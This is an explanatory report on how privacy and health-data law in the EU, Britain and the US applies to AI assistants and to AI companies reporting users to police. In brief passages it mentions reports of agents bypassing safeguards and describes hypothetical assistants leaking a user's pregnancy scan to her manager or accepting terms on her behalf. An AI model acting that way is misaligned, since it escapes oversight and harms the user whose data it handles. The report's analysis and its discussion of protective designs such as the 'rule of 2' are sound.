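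The researchers derived eight criteria from rules for therapists, medical records and private messages. In October 2026, they collected policies from six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) and compared 27 documents with these criteria.

| Criterion | How strongly the study demands it | What the documents disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited reports to this |
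| Imminent harm | Expected, with narrow exceptions | Only OpenAI limited reports to this |
| An identifiable target | Expected, with narrow exceptions | No company required one |
| A judgement based on facts, human review and published deciding factors | Required | OpenAI described the first two; no company published the factors |
| A suitable recipient | Recommended | Only OpenAI limited police reports to risks to others |
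| No more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft named the types of data and said it limits them |
| Separate control over use for punishment | Recommended, as a task for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice of the rules in advance, and of the report afterwards | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI described its criteria and process; no company promised notice afterwards |

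OpenAI's results for serious and imminent harm depend on the researchers' decision to give its safety notice priority over its privacy policy. The notice limits reports to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", while the privacy policy lets the company share data with governments for wider purposes, including protecting property. None of the six companies said which of its documents takes priority. If the broader documents do, no company has limited its reports to serious and imminent harm.

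The study covers public documents, so a company's staff may follow stricter rules than it has published. Three of the researchers made the 48 judgements themselves, and all three agreed on 41. Their criteria are proposals, not current law. But users have only the public documents and cannot learn from them which facts would lead to a report.

### Tumbler Ridge and Florida

Reporting too little and reporting too much can both cause harm. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account whose user had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Cheon and colleagues, OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan.

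In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities before the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Attorney General Niki Sharma announced the case, which was filed in California, and said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was.

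The Florida case began the same month. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had bought a new gun. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and the company alerted the police after its staff reviewed them.

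Deputies arrested her at home on a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a diary. This account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed its role when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

Tumbler Ridge looks like a missed warning. The Florida case may have been a false alarm, but nobody can say whether the woman would have attacked anyone. According to the published account, her messages named a target and suggested that an attack was imminent, and a person reviewed them. Reporting them therefore seems consistent with most of the study's criteria. Whether the state should punish her is a separate question. Some laws on threats require that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and it is unclear whether text written only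 to an AI qualifies.

A company choosing a threshold has to compare the two errors. Suppose *p* is the probability that a user will attack someone, *B* is the benefit of a report that prevents an attack and *C* is the harm of reporting someone who would have done nothing. A report is worthwhile if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *B* is 99 times *C*, the company should report users once the risk exceeds 1 per cent. Of every 100 people reported at exactly that risk, 99 would have done nothing. The threshold should be higher if police often cannot prevent the attack, or if reports discourage other people from seeking help. Evidence of that discouragement comes mainly from research on government surveillance. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about such surveillance.

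OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting users after Tumbler Ridge. Its April 2026 notice allows reports even when the user has not explicitly stated a target, method or time. This may catch more attackers, but it also means reporting more people for what they might do. Cheon and colleagues would keep the requirements for imminence and a target, with an exception for concrete preparations such as getting a weapon or scouting a location. Companies could test such rules against their own past cases, but Christakis found that they have largely not disclosed how often they report users or how often those reports are wrong.

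### What the law allows

Under Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR, a company may use personal data when necessary to protect the "vital interests", essentially the life, of the person concerned or someone else. For health data, Article 9(2)(c) adds that the person concerned must be physically or legally incapable of giving consent. These rules could allow Ana's watch to show paramedics that she is pregnant if she is unconscious, but not if she is awake and refuses. The UK GDPR contains the same exceptions.

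Device makers may not need to rely on vital interests. Apple's privacy page lists other legal bases for its emergency call service, including providing the service, legal obligations and consent. This makes sense for a feature that people can set up in advance, when they are well enough to choose.

Under the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting possible criminal acts or threats to public security to the police. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot makes its provider a hosting service under the Act.

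In the United States, HIPAA lets doctors, hospitals and insurers disclose medical information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to help, which can include the person under threat. HIPAA would cover Ana's clinic, but usually not her assistant.

The Stored Communications Act normally prohibits providers of email and similar services from voluntarily giving the government the contents of messages. In an emergency, a provider may disclose related communications, but does not have to, if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception applies whether the provider acts on its own initiative or responds to an urgent request. Outside emergencies, police generally need a warrant for the contents.

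Congress passed that Act in 1986, and it is uncertain whether it covers chatbots. A company stores a user's messages to Claude, as it would an email, but the user is not writing to another person. If the Act does not cover chatbots, its ban on voluntary disclosure would not apply to the companies that run them, so they would not need its emergency exception. Their own policies would then matter more. Anthropic's policies set different conditions for requested and unrequested disclosures. The company answers urgent requests if it believes that disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death. Its provisions on reports it makes without being asked also cover serious harm to property, and do not mention imminence.

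### Forged requests, later use and notice

Urgent requests attract criminals because the requester can avoid needing a judge's order by claiming there is no time to get one. People have impersonated police officers, sometimes from hacked government email accounts, to obtain customers' addresses and other data. A stalker could do the same to find someone who has fled. A company can reduce this risk by calling the agency on a number it found independently, having a second employee check the request, and sending only what the emergency requires. These checks take time, so the company needs trained staff available day and night.

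Data can remain in use after the emergency ends. When Google's watch detects a lost pulse, the company stores heart-rate and movement data on its servers. Google says it does not sell this data or use it for advertising. Turning the feature off does not delete the data, and users who want it deleted must delete their whole Google account, according to Google's help page. Apple records falls in the Health app unless the wearer answers that they did not fall. An assistant with permission to read that data could mention the fall months later.

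Data reported to the police can later be used to prosecute the user. A company can limit what it sends, but not what investigators do with it. Cheon and colleagues propose that a court separately review any attempt to punish users for the reported conversation itself. Under a similar rule already in American law, prosecutors cannot use addiction treatment records against a patient without a court order or the patient's consent.

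All six companies except xAI have a general policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta say that if an emergency delays this notice, they give it once the reason for the delay has passed. No company promises to tell users later about a report it made on its own initiative, although the reason for secrecy would pass in those cases too. Someone the police investigated and cleared might therefore never learn that a chatbot company had reported them.

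### If Ana falls at work

Ana's Apple Watch might not call anyone if she fell at work. For people aged 18 to 55, Apple turns fall detection on automatically only during workouts, so Ana would have to select "Always on". A reasonable rule would then be:

| Recipient | The fall and her location | Her pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Yes, if she does not respond | Yes, if she has recorded it and turned on sharing |
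| Her chosen contact | Yes, unless she cancels the message | No |
| A first-aider on site | Yes, if she does not respond | No |
| Her manager | Only that she has had an accident | No |

If Ana responds, she decides who hears about the fall. If she does not, paramedics have a good reason to know about the pregnancy, because it can affect which medicines and scans are safe. The first-aider needs to find her quickly but can help without knowing she is pregnant. If the pregnancy changes what the first-aider should do, the dispatcher can give the instruction without explaining why.

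The watch should tell emergency services about Ana's pregnancy only if she has entered it herself. An assistant's guess from her pulse and clinic visits could be wrong, and paramedics might treat it as fact. She should also consider turning off "Show When Locked", a separate setting that lets anyone who picks up her phone read her Medical ID. Emergency services would still receive the details during a call where the service works, but neither her manager nor a paramedic could read them from her locked phone.

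## Which European and British rules apply?

Outside emergencies, Ana's main legal protection in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers companies established in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the main rules up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million (£17.5 million in Britain), whichever is higher.

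The GDPR predates AI assistants, so regulators have published guidance on how they think it applies to them. Courts can disagree with that guidance. The EU has also passed newer laws on AI and health records, parts of which do not apply yet, and it is considering changes to the GDPR.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Binding law | EU since May 2018, UK since January 2021 |
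| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Binding law, applying in stages | Most high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding law, with changes proposed | Since May 2021 |
| European Health Data Space | Binding law, mostly not yet applicable | In stages from March 2027 to March 2031 |
| Spanish and British regulators' papers on agents | Guidance and early views | January and February 2026 |
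| Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR | Proposal | Parliament's position expected in February 2027 |

### Who has to comply

The GDPR does not apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so Ana can let her assistant read a friend's messages without finding a legal basis or writing a privacy notice. But the exemption is narrow. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a homeowner's security camera that also filmed the street. If Ana uses her personal assistant to answer work email, that use is not purely personal either.

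When Muse reads a friend's message, Ana may be exempt from the GDPR, but Meta, the company behind the assistant, is not. Under recital 18, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for processing personal data in household activities.

A company's duties depend on whether it is a controller or a processor, which handles data only on a controller's behalf and under a contract. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, applies these roles to the services an agent contacts. A service that only gives an agent opening hours without learning who wants them has no role under the GDPR. A service that receives personal data to do a job for the controller, such as translating a text, is a processor. An insurer that receives a patient's costs from a clinic's agent is a controller, just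 as it would be if a clerk had sent them.

Applied to Ana, this reasoning gives roughly the following roles:

| Who | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | None, for private use | Household exemption |
| Her assistant's provider | Controller | It decides how long to keep her data and whether to train models on it |
| A cloud company that stores the data | Processor | It follows the provider's instructions |
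| The exercise booking service | Separate controller | It uses the booking for its own business |
| Her employer | Controller | It chose the work assistant and what to use it for |
| The work assistant's provider | Usually a processor | It becomes a controller for any purpose of its own, such as training |

Ana needs to know these roles to send a complaint or deletion request to the right company. Christakis doubts that users of the five health products can work them out, because intermediaries such as HealthEx add further layers.

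### A legal basis, and another condition for health data

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. For the tasks Ana requests, the provider can usually rely on its contract with her. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21) that this basis covers only data use that is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Data use that is merely helpful or mentioned in the contract does not qualify.

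Reading Ana's calendar to find a free evening passes this test, but building a profile of her to personalise later answers may not, because the Court doubted that Facebook needed to personalise content to run a social network. An assistant's provider has a better argument than Facebook had, since many people choose an assistant because it remembers them.

The provider has no contract with the friends and colleagues who write to Ana, so it would probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing their data. That basis requires a genuine interest, a need for the data, and a judgement that the other person's rights do not outweigh that interest.

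Health data is one of the special categories that Article 9 protects more strictly. A controller needs a legal basis and must also meet one of the conditions in that article, which do not include a contract or legitimate interests. The provider will therefore usually need Ana's explicit consent to process her pulse readings and medical records.

Other people's health data is harder to deal with. If a friend tells Ana by email that he has cancer, her assistant's provider does not have his consent. Search engines had a similar problem. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 applies to them, but in effect only once someone asks them to remove a result. A Cologne appeal court used similar reasoning in 2025, in interim proceedings over Meta's plan to train AI on public posts. It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to private messages, because both cases concerned material that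 was already online.

### When a guess counts as health data

Three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest that Article 9 can apply if Ana's assistant infers that she is pregnant, even if she never tells it.

In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing data that indirectly reveals sensitive information counts as processing special category data. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an official website published the declarations, including the name of each official's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

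*Meta Platforms* concerned Meta's recording of people's visits to other websites and apps, which it linked to their Facebook accounts. The Court ruled that Article 9 applies when such a visit reveals sensitive information, even if the information is incorrect or Meta was not looking for it. The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

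In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that customers' orders for medicines, with their names and delivery addresses, were health data. A German pharmacist had sold the medicines through Amazon. They needed no prescription, but only pharmacies were allowed to sell them. Customers might have been buying for someone else, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customers themselves.

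If Ana's assistant saves a note that she may be pregnant, the note is probably health data, even if the assistant is wrong. The false claim of pregnancy that ChatGPT made to Amanda Caswell would be covered too.

It is less clear whether Article 9 covers the data behind the guess. Both a pulse reading and a supermarket receipt can help reveal a pregnancy. If Article 9 covered everything from which someone could deduce an illness or a pregnancy, it would cover most of what an assistant reads. The Court has not said how probable a deduction must be. In the earlier example, a flag based on watch data was right 15.5 per cent of the time, rising to about 65 per cent with repeated clinic visits, and it is uncertain whether either figure is enough. The ruling on mixed data may settle many cases anyway. If an assistant copies Ana's whole inbox and one email is from an antenatal clinic, the provider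 arguably needs an Article 9 condition for all of it.

British courts may take these rulings into account but don't have to follow them, because the Court issued them after Britain left the EU's legal system. In its guidance, Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has considered how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A weak guess that nobody acts on could therefore fall outside the special categories in Britain but inside them in the EU.

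### Purposes, memory and deletion

A controller must collect data for specific purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. If Ana consented to share her pulse readings to get comments on her running, searching them for signs of pregnancy would be a different purpose and would generally need new consent. A provider might try to avoid this by stating a purpose as broad as "personalised assistance". The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of AI agents.

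A controller must also use no more data than the purpose requires. In the AEPD's example, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the list and processing everyone's data. Similarly, when Ana asks her assistant to find a free evening, it could check only which hours are busy. The GDPR covers exposure as well as leakage, so loading the entry about her scan could break this rule even if the assistant never mentions the scan.

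The GDPR sets no fixed storage periods. The controller must decide how long it needs the data and tell people, or at least explain how it decides. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) asks whether an agent that handles complaints needs to remember past customers' personal data to learn from their cases. Often the agent could keep a record of how the complaint was resolved and delete the customer's name.

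Ana can ask the provider for a copy of her data, including what it has inferred about her, and it must normally answer within a month. She can also have false information corrected and, in many cases, have data erased. The AEPD says that agents' memories and logs must be designed to make this possible. Logs need particular care because they can contain data about people who have nothing to do with the task.

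Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the British regulator accepts that removing someone's data from a trained model is still an open problem. Moving to another provider can also be difficult. The GDPR often entitles people to switch to a competitor and take the data they provided with them, but Christakis found nothing in the design of the five health products that supports this. A user who has connected years of records to one of these products may be reluctant to start again elsewhere.

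### Automated decisions and impact assessments

Suppose Ana's employer uses software to rank staff for a year-long project, and the software ranks her last because of her absences. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The limits are tighter for health data.

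The AEPD advises organisations to consider whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, have a lasting effect or lead to discrimination. Losing a year's project might meet this test, while receiving an automatic summary of industry events would not.

Having a manager approve the ranking does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who always follows the software.

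Britain has relaxed these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make significant decisions automatically in more cases if they offer safeguards, such as a way to get a human to intervene, but stricter limits remain for decisions based on special category data. Whether the ranking used health data would therefore make more difference to Ana in Britain than in the EU. The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming in November, according to its report on AI in advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

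An email that tells Ana's manager about her scan is not an automated decision in this sense. The AEPD treats such messages as a separate risk to confidentiality. It recommends making agents' actions reversible where possible, but that can't help once her manager has read the email.

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting anything likely to pose a high risk to people. The GDPR specifically requires one for large-scale use of special category data. AEPD says using an agent does not always trigger this duty, but a service that reads the medical records of many thousands of people almost certainly does. The assessment should cover the danger Christakis sees in a few companies holding so much health data, since a single breach could affect people in dozens of countries. Companies do not have to publish their assessments, so Ana may never see the one for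 her assistant.

### Spain's guidance on memory and the "rule of 2"

The AEPD wrote its guidance for organisations that use agents to process personal data. It explicitly excludes domestic use but adds that such use may still raise legal questions. The guidance therefore applies more directly to the assistant Ana's employer provides than to the one she uses at home.

Organisations should map where an agent's data goes, identify every outside company involved and record each one's role. This is manageable for an agent with a fixed routine, but harder for one that chooses its own tools and may contact different services each time. Lists of approved services, which the AEPD also recommends, would limit which services an agent can contact. The authority warns that an agent might accept terms or give consent on a user's behalf, and says organisations should not allow this without some control.

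The AEPD's guidance recommends separating agents' memories. If a customer-service agent stores every case in one memory, a later customer could draw out details about an earlier one, and the risk grows when one memory serves several kinds of work. Suppose Ana asks her employer's assistant about maternity pay, and her manager later asks it who is free in the spring. With separate memories for personnel questions and scheduling, her question could not influence the answer. Other measures in the guidance include strict storage periods and turning memory off.

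The "rule of 2" comes from a 2021 security rule for web browsers, which Meta and others later adapted for AI agents. Under the adapted rule, an agent should have at most two of these without human supervision: unchecked input, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically.

| What the agent has | What the organisation must prevent |
|---|---|
| Unchecked input and sensitive data | Actions without human supervision |
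| Sensitive data and automatic actions | Input without guarantees of its integrity and security |
| Unchecked input and automatic actions | Access to sensitive or personal data |

An assistant that answers email by itself breaks the rule because it can receive messages from anyone, read the inbox and send replies. The AEPD says an organisation should not allow this configuration. The assistant would comply if Ana had to approve each reply.

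The rule mainly protects against attackers and does much less to prevent ordinary leaks. If Ana asks the assistant to decline a meeting, her request is trusted input, so the assistant may read her calendar and send the email without breaking the rule. That email could still reveal the scan to her manager. AEPD describes the rule as a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity and says organisations must assess other risks separately.

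### The British regulator and the launch of Muse

The ICO's January 2026 report, *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, contains early views and four scenarios for the next two to five years. It is not formal guidance. The new risks it lists include unintended inferences of special category data, agents that use more data than a task needs, and personal assistants that concentrate personal information. The ICO concluded that design choices, such as which databases an agent can access, affect how the law applies and how easily people can use their rights. It also says agents could help people manage their privacy.

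In October, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed their data practices or promised to. According to Heaton, their commitments cover clearer explanations of how they train models on personal data and better ways for people to use their rights. The ICO also contacted several developers after reports that agents had bypassed safeguards, and asked for evidence on agents by 20 November. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

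Meta had launched Muse in Britain by 24 November. Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). The wider public includes people who have never used Muse but whose messages are in a user's inbox.

Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. The ICO has not approved Muse or made a finding on whether it complies with the law, and says Meta is responsible for compliance. The ICO may still learn of problems sooner through the scheme than through complaints. If Meta stopped cooperating, the ICO could use its legal powers to demand information.

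### What the AI Act, device rules and health-record law add

The EU's AI Act sets rules according to what an AI system is for. A general personal assistant is usually not "high-risk", the category with the most duties. But since 2 August 2026, providers of new systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. For example, if Ana's assistant negotiates a meeting with her manager, he should be able to tell that he is dealing with AI.

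An employer's system is high-risk if it is meant to evaluate workers or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. This probably includes software that ranks staff for a project. The duties include human oversight, record-keeping and telling workers about the system. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley and Slovenia's regulator AKOS both give the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, Ana depends mainly on the GDPR and employment law, along with the AI Act's existing bans, such as the one on inferring emotions at work.

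The July regulation also lets more companies use special category data to detect and correct bias in AI where strictly necessary. An employer could perhaps use pregnancy data to check whether its ranking software disadvantages pregnant staff, but it could not rely on this exception to rank them.

The Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. Software for general wellbeing is exempt, so an assistant that comments on Ana's sleep may need no approval. An assistant that a company sells to detect heart failure would be a medical device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale. Such AI software will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, which Cooley says will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

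This could change before then. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a European Commission proposal, published on 16 December 2025, to simplify the device rules and amend the list that connects them to the AI Act. Britain has its own device rules, and neither the AI Act nor the European Health Data Space applies to services offered only there.

The European Health Data Space is an EU law on access to electronic health records. It entered into force in March 2025, and its general rules apply from March 2027. From March 2029, people throughout the EU will be able to view and download summaries of their medical records and their prescriptions in a common format. Test results, medical images and hospital discharge reports will follow in March 2031. Ana could then give her assistant records from any EU country without needing a company like HealthEx to retrieve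 them.

The same law lets researchers and companies use health data for purposes such as research if they get a permit from a public body. Christakis points out that an AI company could learn similar things without a permit from records its users had agreed to share. Public researchers could then face stricter controls than a company with more data. He wants European lawmakers to deal with this before the health products arrive.

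### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two sets of changes to the EU's digital laws. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive were still a proposal in December 2026.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that data would not count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. A company with Ana's watch recordings but not her name might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if someone else could recognise her from the way she moves. The EU's data protection authorities objected. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments decided to keep the present definition and add standards for replacing names with codes.

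The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the position would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, although people could object. White adds that it would allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. It would also let companies read information on someone's device without consent in more cases, for example to measure audiences or keep the device secure.

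Some governments thought the changes did too little. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained in June that there was "not much simplification left". According to Rudl, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Unions and consumer groups have attacked the whole package for weakening people's rights.

One of the Commission's proposals would let organisations refuse a request for access to data when they consider that the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and Ana might want to use one to find out whether her manager had seen a summary that mentioned her scan. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package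 would weaken workers' data rights.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the draft largely preserved safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February, after which it will negotiate the final text with the governments. Until they finish, the existing GDPR applies.

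### Did Europeans miss out on privacy protections?

Christakis argues that launching the five health products only in the United States needlessly denied Europeans stricter privacy for health conversations. Each company bundled that protection with connections to medical records and wearables. In his view, only the connections create difficulties under Article 9, the device rules and the AI Act.

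A company could therefore have offered the privacy protections everywhere first and added the connections where the law allowed. Instead, people in places with strong data protection laws could not use the most protective version of the products. Europeans already discuss their health with chatbots, and keeping those conversations in a separate memory and not training on them would have brought them closer to what the GDPR requires.

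Christakis is probably right that stronger privacy settings alone would have created no new legal obstacle under the GDPR. How the medical device rules would apply is a little less certain, because they depend on what a product is for. A company that advertises a special area for health questions as a place to understand symptoms might find it harder to claim that its chatbot has no medical purpose. It could reduce this risk by calling the area a private mode for any sensitive subject.

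He also doesn't show that regulation was the companies' main reason for staying away. They might have started in the United States even without the GDPR, because an American company can access records from thousands of hospitals through one intermediary. European records are spread across national systems that will not share a common format for years.

The health features Europeans missed have also become less valuable. By November 2026, OpenAI had dropped both the separate health area and its promise not to train on conversations that used medical records. If company policy had been their only protection, Europeans would have been in the same position as Americans, but the GDPR would have given them grounds to challenge the change.

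Muse's arrival in Britain supports the other half of his argument. Meta could launch an agent there that reads email, including messages from clinics, while dedicated health products stayed in the United States. In London, Ana could therefore use an assistant that has access to her health data, but not one of the health products that have special rules for handling that data.

Christakis suggests testing health products under supervision in regulatory sandboxes, which the AI Act already provides for, rather than exempting them from Europe's rules. Companies could enter the market if they proved that their safeguards work. The July amendments gave EU countries another year, until 2 August 2027, to set up the sandboxes.

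## Which United States rules apply?

If Ana lived in the United States, no single law would protect her pulse readings as the GDPR does in Europe. Federal privacy law mostly regulates particular kinds of organisation, so the same reading can have strong protection at a hospital and very little at a data broker, a company that buys and sells personal data. State laws fill some of the gaps, but they differ widely.

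### One pulse reading in four places

Suppose Ana's watch records a resting pulse of 88 beats a minute and sends it to the watch maker's cloud. She shows the reading to her doctor, who adds it to her hospital record. Later she connects the watch and the hospital record to her AI assistant. She also uses a fitness app whose advertising code passes the reading to a data broker.

| Who holds the copy | Main federal rules | State rules that may add protection |
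|---|---|---|
| Hospital | HIPAA | Medical confidentiality laws |
| Watch maker | Health Breach Notification Rule, ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Health-data and consumer privacy laws |
| Personal assistant | The same as for the watch maker | The same, and in California perhaps medical confidentiality law |
| Data broker | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Limits on selling health data, and rights to have brokers delete it |

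### When a record leaves HIPAA

HIPAA applies only to "covered entities" and their business associates, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and healthcare providers that send insurance claims and similar transactions electronically. Business associates are contractors that handle patients' data for covered entities.

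The hospital may use Ana's pulse reading to treat her, bill her insurer and run its services without asking her each time. It generally needs her written authorisation to sell the reading or use it for marketing. For many purposes other than treatment, it must also use or disclose only the minimum necessary. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a paper on sharing wearable data with AI agents, notes that this limit does not apply when a hospital gives patients their own information.

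Patients have a right to a copy of their records, normally within 30 days, and can send it to an app. HIPAA still covers the hospital's original but usually not the app's copy. Christakis found that none of the five consumer health assistants operates as a covered entity under HIPAA.

Whether HIPAA applies depends on the company's role, not on how sensitive the data is. If a hospital hired an AI company to run an assistant for its patients, the company would be a business associate and HIPAA would apply. Anthropic offers Claude to both hospitals and individuals, so it could hold two copies of the same pulse reading under different rules.

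HIPAA's protection of hospital records is also limited. Patients cannot sue under it, and police can get records with a court order, a warrant or some kinds of subpoena. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that barred covered entities from disclosing records to help investigate people over lawful reproductive care. A federal judge in Texas struck down most of the rule in June 2025, in *Purl v. HHS*.

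### Breach notices and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, is the main federal regulator outside HIPAA. Its Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies that offer personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are mainly for the individual's own use. An assistant that combines Apple Health with hospital records seems to fit this definition. Muse is a harder case because an inbox containing a clinic's email is not obviously a health record.

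If someone obtains identifiable health data from such a record without the individual's authorisation, the company must tell the people affected within 60 days. It must also tell the FTC, and sometimes the media. Since 2024, the rule's definition of a breach has expressly included a company's own unauthorised disclosures, not just hacking. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first two cases under the Health Breach Notification Rule in 2023. It alleged that the discount-prescription service GoodRx and the maker of the ovulation app Premom had shared users' health data with outside companies without permission. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, and Premom's maker agreed to pay $100,000.

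The rule would help Ana if the watch maker secretly sent her readings to advertisers. It does not stop a company from inferring that she is pregnant or require notice of sharing she has authorised. If her assistant emailed her manager about a scan, the provider might argue that she had authorised the message by letting the assistant write for her.

Section 5 of the FTC Act also bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

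Deception law holds companies to their promises, so it places few limits on a company that promises little. Unfairness law can apply even when a company has made no promise. In 2023, the FTC accused the genetic-testing company 1Health of unfairly loosening its privacy policy for data it had already collected, without adequately notifying customers or getting their consent. Whether OpenAI's 2026 changes to its health terms raise the same problem would depend on whether the new terms apply to older conversations and what users agreed to.

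The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It often obtains an order about future conduct instead, and can seek penalties only if the company violates that order. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also removed the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, describes both section 5 and the breach rule as less stringent than HIPAA.

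### Stronger rules in Washington and California

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, comes closest to covering what Ana's assistant might work out. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including information that software infers from other data. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a shop that assigns customers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. The score is health data even if the purchases are ordinary shopping data.

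A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the person requested. Sharing requires separate consent, and selling requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. If Ana lived in Seattle, a broker could not lawfully sell her pregnancy score without her signature.

The Act also restricts the use of geofences, which are virtual boundaries that detect phones. Within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of a healthcare facility, a company may not use one to track people seeking care, collect their health data or send them health-related advertising.

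People can sue under the Act, and it applies to companies of any size. In the first such lawsuit, filed in February 2025, a Washington resident alleged that Amazon had collected location data through code in other companies' apps. But the Act does not protect people acting as employees, so it would not cover the wristband Ana's employer gives her. For that, she would depend on federal limits on employers' medical enquiries.

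Other states have narrower laws that could help her. Since July 2025, Virginia has required businesses to get consent before they obtain, disclose or sell reproductive health information. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent.

California mostly lets people opt out instead. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, sensitive information includes health data, precise location and the contents of messages not meant for the business. Residents can tell a business to use such information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service they requested. This right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about the person. It would therefore cover a business that reads Ana's pulse to guess whether she is pregnant, but not one that reads it only to display it.

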